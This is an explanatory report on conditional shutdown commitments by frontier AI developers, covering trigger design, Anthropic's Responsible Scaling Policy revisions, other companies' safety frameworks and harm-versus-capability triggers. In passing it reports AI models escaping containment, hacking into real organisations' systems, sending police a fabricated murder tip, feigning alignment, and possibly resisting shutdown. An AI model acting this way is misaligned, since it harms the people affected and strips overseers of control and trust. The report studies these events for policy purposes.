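# Conditional shutdown commitments for frontier AI developers: triggers, credibility and political cost

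## What is a conditional shutdown commitment?

A conditional shutdown commitment is an AI developer's promise to halt specified AI work if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Some commitments have a harm trigger, which is actual damage such as deaths, injuries or financial loss. Others have a capability trigger, which is a test result showing that a model could do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been harmed. These commitments matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

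"Shutdown" can mean that a developer stops training a model, stops its own staff from using it, withdraws it from customers, or closes altogether. These steps have different drawbacks and remove different dangers.

### Training, internal use and release

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding it for outputs they want. Developers alternate this work with tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developing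 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A halt to training leaves expensive chips idle and delays the next model, but customers may notice nothing, because finished models keep running. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. Proposals for governments often also restrict training while leaving existing models in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes an international regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power but still permit the use of existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

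Internal deployment comes between training and release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. During that time the model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and staff may run versions without the usual safety filters. Outsiders see little of this. A developer that promises only to withhold a model from the public can keep using it internally. Halting internal use as well would deprive the developer of its best research tool.

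External deployment gives customers access to the model. Withholding a new model costs the developer future revenue, as when OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Withdrawing a model already in service is harder because people and businesses depend on it. Withdrawing an open-weight model is impossible because anyone can download its weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

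### The five parts of a complete promise

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls on one leading company to close now, without waiting for any trigger. It also puts a fair challenge to people who think a company should shut down in some circumstances but not yet. Under what conditions? How will anyone know that those conditions have arrived? And why expect the company to follow through? A complete commitment has to answer these questions and two more, about what stops and when it may start again. That gives five parts:

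1. the trigger;
2. who judges whether the trigger has occurred;
3. the scope of the halt, meaning which activities stop;
4. the resumption condition, meaning what the developer must show before restarting;
5. what happens if the developer breaks the promise.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early proposal that included much of this. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR's headings were limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability meant verification, outside criticism and orderly amendment, so the fifth part in the list above requires something more.

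A shutdown commitment without a trigger is only a promise to be careful. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that development should therefore pause. The exercise is easily biased, because one can pick a condition that has already come true. But the same problem is a reason for developers to fix the wording early, so that others can hold them to it.

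The choice of judge matters because test results can be disputed. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may reply that the test was too crude, and may be right. METR (2024) thought developers should often respond by pausing to build a better test, but warned that they would face intense pressure, and have ample opportunity, to design one that produces the result they want. A developer that is the only judge can therefore comply with the wording of its commitment without ever stopping. One remedy is to let someone else decide. Under a Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in TIME, the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide when AI had come too close to escaping human control.

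A conditional shutdown commitment should specify which activity the developer will stop. Otherwise the developer can choose whichever is easiest to give up, and stopping the wrong activity leaves the danger in place. Suppose that a model could help to make a biological weapon. METR proposed in 2023 that if the developer cannot stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If thieves could steal the model's weights, the developer should secure them as far as possible and build no more such models until its security improves. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, matches the same halts to the same weaknesses in its frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives another reason to cover training, which is that developers can detect and correct some failures,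 such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, only while training is under way.

If a commitment has no resumption condition, the developer could restart the next day and still claim to have kept its word. It might also fear that a halt would never end, which gives it a strong reason not to find that the trigger has occurred. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats how to relax limits as a separate design problem, and notes that most proposals envision an end to them because broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI. A resumption condition can also apply to each piece of work separately. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one by one and restarted those it judged safe, though it was still defining its new security requirements in the following weeks.

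If breaching a commitment has no consequences, the commitment lasts only as long as the developer wishes to keep it. The consequence might be a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment, but loose drafting can mean that no conduct counts as a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Because the policy says "may", xAI would not breach this wording by leaving the system running.

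### Pauses, bans and off switches

A conditional shutdown commitment is a company's promise to pause development if a model reaches a set level of risk in standardised tests, and to resume only once it has produced enough evidence that the harm will not follow. For instance, a developer might have to pause when its model can do 80% of the subtasks involved in replicating itself without human help, with 80% reliability. Participants in a 2023 debate over pausing AI discussed the conditional pause as a rule for regulators to impose, and compared it with three alternatives. Under iterative deployment, developers release each new model, watch for harm, and keep a way to roll the release back. An unconditional temporary pause would start at once, say with a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. A permanent pause would extend to research on new training methods and better chips.

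Supporters of a conditional pause argued that pausing later would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and that clearer evidence of danger by then would make people more willing to sustain the pause. They also expected wider support because nobody would have to stop something they were already doing. They conceded that a blanket pause is simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. Either kind of pause could let less cautious rivals catch up, and progress could be unusually fast once it ends.

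The disagreement was largely about whether anyone could define the trigger. Supporters thought tests could identify the dangerous level with a margin to spare. An opponent doubted that there was a clear criterion for unacceptable risk, pointed out that treaties take years to negotiate, and wanted a blanket limit on very large models until a testing regime existed. The opponent had a point, because a conditional pause whose trigger fires too late protects no better than iterative deployment.

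A ban can, in principle, be temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restrictions that would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One candidate condition for lifting them is that a research field has a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Such an agreement has a resumption condition but no trigger, since the restrictions apply from the start.

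A commitment to switch a model off is separate from the technical ability to do so, and a developer can have either without the other. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the off switch failed during an incident at OpenAI in September 2026. Such failures could become more likely as models grow more capable, because a model that had come to aim at its own preservation might interfere with the switch before its developer recognised the danger. The distinction between ability and decision also applies to governments. *The Closing Window* is about preserving their ability to restrain AI, should they decide to use it.

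### A worked example

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on responsible scaling policies, wrote a primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does. A developer whose safeguards are ready in time therefore never has to stop.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to guide a malicious novice to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In notes to the primer, he describes a novice who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and he suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10%. He doesn't set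 a threshold for "catastrophic", but gives the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

No one can test for this directly. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group made and released a weapon. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. They can also have human experts stand in for the model to learn which steps advice helps most with. The usual method takes less work. Testers ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task and treat poor answers as evidence that it is far from the tripwire. Good answers are much weaker evidence that the model has reached the tripwire, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest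 that the tripwire is near.

If the model has the capability, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear. Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause, under which a developer might continue if a rival outside the scheme were close to building something more capable.

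When Karnofsky wrote, the best models probably fell short of the tripwire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons. Although they had no clear finding that the tripwire had been reached, they added safeguards when they released the models. The if-then form permits this response.

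The table compares Karnofsky's version with one rewritten to use a harm trigger. The rewrite is only an illustration, and its figure of ten deaths is a placeholder.

| Part | Karnofsky's version (capability trigger) | Rewritten version (harm trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests suggest that the model could guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon, or is close to doing so | A chemical or biological attack kills at least ten people, and the attackers had substantial help from the model |
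| Judge | The developer's own testers, with outside auditors to check them | Investigators with access to the attackers' devices and the developer's records |
| Scope | Deployment and storage of the model, and probably further development, unless the safeguards are ready | All use of the model, inside and outside the company, and training of anything as capable |
| Resumption | Expert testers fail to extract the advice, and theft of the weights is highly unlikely | The developer explains how the attackers got the help, and outside testers cannot get it again |
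| Breach | Exposure by auditors or the board; legal penalties only if regulators adopt the rule | The same |

Karnofsky's judge has to estimate what a model could do. Under the rewritten promise, investigators instead have to establish what the model did in an attack, when the attackers may also have used textbooks, search engines and a rival's model. A developer can avoid a halt under the capability trigger by having safeguards ready, but the harm trigger fires only after the safeguards have failed and people have died. If the attackers were running a stolen or downloaded copy of the model, the halt does not stop them from using it.

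Suppose, finally, that the police arrest the group a week before the attack. This is a near miss, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. The model is as dangerous as it would have been after ten deaths, but the rewritten promise requires nothing of the developer unless its trigger includes near misses. Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for risks where prevention is feasible. He thought harms that build up over many smaller incidents might be better handled by noticing and reacting to them.

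## What have AI developers promised to stop for, and do the promises still stand?

Frontier developers have mostly promised to stop if their models reach certain capabilities, or if they themselves judge the risk too high. Hardly any have promised to stop because harm has occurred. The best-known promise was Anthropic's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with narrower commitments that depend largely on what its rivals do.

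### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company, in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, was meant for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and required filters to block dangerous content and better defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

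People disagree about how firmly Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A company that honours such a commitment has to stop when its protections fall behind, whether or not it uses the word "pause". Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has called the commitments to pause "implied". Williams and Freund note that others think they were stronger.

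The first version also had an escape clause, in a footnote, that covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its own protections if any other developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said it would also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

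Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping the basic commitment while making the policy more flexible. Much of the flexibility concerned the trigger. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had automatically required stronger protections, but it became a checkpoint that required more testing. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six.

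Some of these changes followed lapses that the company disclosed itself. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the models of 2024. Still, the new wording gave the company more discretion to decide whether it had reached the point where it would have to stop.

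The promise led Anthropic to develop better filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the filters.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protections and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. On its face this is a conditional shutdown commitment by most of the industry, though each company chooses its own thresholds,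 so what it has promised depends on the framework it then writes.

Twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's comparison of the twelve treats halting deployment and halting development as separate elements. Amazon, for example, promised not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards, but can still continue developing the model. The table gives the halt clauses of five other developers as published in 2025.

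| Developer and date | What would prompt a halt | What would stop | How firm the wording is | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Further development | Firm, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
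| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model nears a critical capability level and the available protections may not be enough | Deployment or further development | A halt is one response that the company may choose | Internal review councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Development | Firm, though a few experts would keep access to the model | Senior leaders |
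| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Firm | Senior executives |
| xAI, August 2025 | Leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | The system concerned | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | xAI |

Every developer in the table judges for itself whether its trigger has been met. Microsoft's promise is the broadest and simplest, but it has no measurable threshold, so an outsider would struggle to show that Microsoft had broken it. OpenAI describes the dangerous capabilities in more detail but makes an exception if a rival is careless.

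None of the five rows has a trigger based on harm already done. The xAI clause comes closest because it applies to a system already in use, but it depends on the chance of a future catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it uses this definition to decide which capabilities deserve attention. An accident that killed a thousand people would not in itself oblige OpenAI to stop under this clause, although the company might well stop anyway.

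*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how developers identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. On halting development, four developers shared the top score of 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52% overall. The grades apply to written policies, and a developer with a vague policy might still behave cautiously, but they show how little a customer or regulator could hold most developers to. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite, so it graded an Anthropic policy that still contained the pause commitment.

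Six AI companies have since made a further joint promise, signing an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful developer that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead. Its second reason, which is relevant to triggers in general, was that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, as Anthropic (2026) reported when announcing the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left it unable to argue strongly that the risk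 was either low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic's most important removal was its general commitment not to train or deploy a model unless it could keep the risks acceptable. It also used to specify protections for two levels of capability ahead, and now does so only for the next one. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, but does not promise to do so alone. The policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or refers to hacking, which earlier versions listed as a capability under assessment.

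Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the old threshold, and the company published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway. But the episode shows how easily a developer that writes and judges its own trigger can change it when a decision is close.

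Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promises to maintain them, or something at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. That makes the commitment unilateral, though modest, since the protections were already in place. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even this commitment. The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and a channel for employees to report breaches anonymously.

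Anthropic replaced its old commitment with a set of industry-wide recommendations. For each threshold, it describes the argument that any frontier developer should be able to make. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, the developer should make a strong argument that access to the model, or theft of it, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If models could automate AI research, the argument should cover the best-resourced states and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

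Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger protections if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Both policies allow Anthropic to proceed when a rival is careless, but under the old one it would have had to invoke an exception, which might have been embarrassing.

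### What the new reports and goals can do

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic intends to reach but says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for the company's rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the roadmap of 19 October includes a new goal, a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

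Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one it has to assess the overall risk from its public models and some internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also contains Claude's review of the argument.

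Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

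These reports give outsiders new information, especially about models that Anthropic uses internally, but they do not require the company to stop. Anthropic could publish a report that describes a high level of risk, cite its rivals' actions to justify going ahead, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke much less reaction than a pause would have. They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one that it would not follow. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

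### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to halt. It describes three competitive situations, two of which can require a delay. Both involve what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation also ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, for example because a rival has caught up.

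The other obligation applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protections, and will delay its work until it does.

In the remaining situation, a competitor has adopted a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

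One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both obligations to delay. If a competitor is about to build a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. The appendix then leaves Anthropic free to continue, even though the public would be in most danger in this situation. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because the obligations depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

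Of the five parts of a complete promise, Appendix A has a trigger, a scope and a resumption condition. Anthropic itself is the judge, and there is no stated penalty for a breach. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

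### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the general commitment to pause. Version 3.1, of 2 April, stated explicitly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it, which Anthropic described as clarifying what was already true. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, that it "would strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in situations that the appendix does not cover. Under this wording, Anthropic can consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word.

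Other changes affected who can check Anthropic's judgement. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the group entitled to read the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made this change because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive.

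The company also redefined two of its triggers. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help a team make novel weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. From version 3.3, the weapons need only be comparable to Covid-19, but the model must be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist. The threshold now covers less damaging weapons but probably requires a more capable model.

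The definition of automated research mattered more, because both obligations to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

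Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. A developer that doubled this pace would achieve an 81-fold increase (nine times nine) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic also would not count a case in which AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles kept the overall pace from rising.

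By the autumn Anthropic was close to this threshold or past it. METR, which had access to extensive private data, disagreed with part of the company's August assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

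Five days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing, in which the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

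Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed protections in place before continuing after a dramatic acceleration of this kind. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must delay only if the threshold is met and either it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can show that their models are safe.

### A delay that no promise required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also limited its employees' use of the model. Without better safeguards, the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking, and the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable system. Anthropic said that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied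 by January. It also planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to help train later ones.

This halt had a commercial cost and covered internal use as well as release. But CyberScoop links it to weak safeguards and a summer of escapes by several companies' models, not to any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Misuse for hacking is not among the policy's four thresholds. Unauthorised action by a model could fall under the threshold for misaligned systems, but only if it might make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic chose the trigger at the time, and it will decide when the safeguards are good enough. The episode is good evidence that the company will accept some delay without being bound to, but weaker evidence that it would accept a longer pause or one that a rival could exploit.

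Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much larger promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, and he specifies no test for it.

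## Should harm that has happened be the trigger, or danger measured beforehand?

A developer that waits for harm may stop too late, though it may never find that it has to stop if it relies on tests instead. When the harm would be irreversible, as with an engineered pandemic, the trigger has to be a measured capability or a near miss. Harm that has happened is a suitable trigger when the damage is limited and likely to recur, and it can also be a backstop in case the tests were wrong.

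### Five tests of a trigger

A trigger is useful only if people can observe it and trace it to a particular model. It also has to come early enough for the halt to prevent harm, be hard for the developer to manipulate, and convince the public that a halt is justified.

| Test | Harm trigger | Capability trigger | Near-miss trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people observe it? | Yes, if the damage is large | Only through tests, which may miss an ability | Often only in the developer's own records |
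| Can they trace it to a model? | With difficulty, if several tools or people contributed | Yes, because testers examine one model at a time | Yes, if the developer kept logs |
| Does it come in time? | Not for the first victims | Yes, if the threshold leaves a margin | Only if a near miss happens to precede the disaster |
| Can the developer game it? | By concealing or reclassifying incidents | By choosing weak tests or moving the threshold | By not looking, or by calling the incident minor |
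| Will the public accept a halt? | Readily | Less readily, because nothing has happened yet | It depends how alarming the incident was |

Harm triggers and capability triggers have almost opposite strengths. Near misses have some of the advantages of both, since they are real events that happen before the damage, but finding them depends heavily on the developer's willingness to look.

### Why a harm trigger is harder to argue with

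People argue less about whether a disaster occurred than about what a test result means. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes how tests can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it when testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it better tools. A model that seems to have the ability may only be repeating memorised solutions to similar problems from its training. Either possibility gives a developer a credible reason to doubt an unwelcome result.

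*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. When he wrote it, Karnofsky had worked on Anthropic's capability triggers for about a year and a half, and the company had spent more than nine months in that zone over biological weapons. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for a halt to protect people, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

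The grey zone also allows wishful judgement. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or automated research would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund report the same incentive. Karnofsky was defending the decision to drop the commitment, so he had a reason to stress its faults, but his admission is more believable because it reflects badly on his employer.

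After a death or a break-in, police, coroners and insurers can establish much of what happened without the developer's permission, and the public can understand it without following a dispute about test design. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary should also find a harm trigger easy to accept, because it expects never to have to shut down.

Capability triggers share some of that last advantage. Karnofsky's primer presents them as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who expect it late or never, because the sceptics need only agree to pay for some testing. A harm trigger also leaves room for dispute, because people who agree that an attack took place may still disagree about how much a model contributed to it.

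### Irreversible damage and the reward for concealment

A shutdown triggered by harm can prevent only later harm. That may be tolerable for a fault like a defective brake, which hurts a few people at a time and which engineers can repair. Waiting for harm makes much less sense if the first event is a pandemic. A shutdown also fails if a model has copied itself to computers the developer does not control, because switching off the developer's own machines would no longer remove the danger.

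Capability triggers give people time to prepare. A developer that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years can work out what safeguards it will need by then and hire the staff to build them. Capability triggers also let several developers pause before anyone is hurt. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a frontier developer pause certain research and development whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, and they would all restart only when they had met agreed safety thresholds.

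The other objection to harm triggers is that they discourage developers from looking for incidents and reporting them honestly. If an incident will stop the company's work, the employee who discovers it causes their colleagues' work to stop, and every manager has a reason to hope that nobody looks too closely. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that judging outcomes instead of decisions encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing sick patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its record without lying, by blaming incidents on customers, running fewer tests in realistic conditions, or searching its logs less thoroughly.

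The number of known incidents already depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious.

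Suppose that Anthropic had promised to halt after four such incidents. The condition would already have been met in July, when the company announced the first three, but nobody would have known until August. The search also started late. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the earliest of the three incidents was about three months old. Anthropic kept looking even after its first findings were embarrassing, and it published the result. But no halt depended on the number, and a company facing one might have stopped after the first scan.

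### The Philadelphia tip and other near misses

Small incidents can go unnoticed even when nobody is concealing them. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form.

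Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains why the instructions did not prevent this. They prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

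*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, and the department called the delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They had held the evidence for almost twelve weeks without knowing that an AI model had written it, so outside reporting could not have made up for Anthropic's failure to look.

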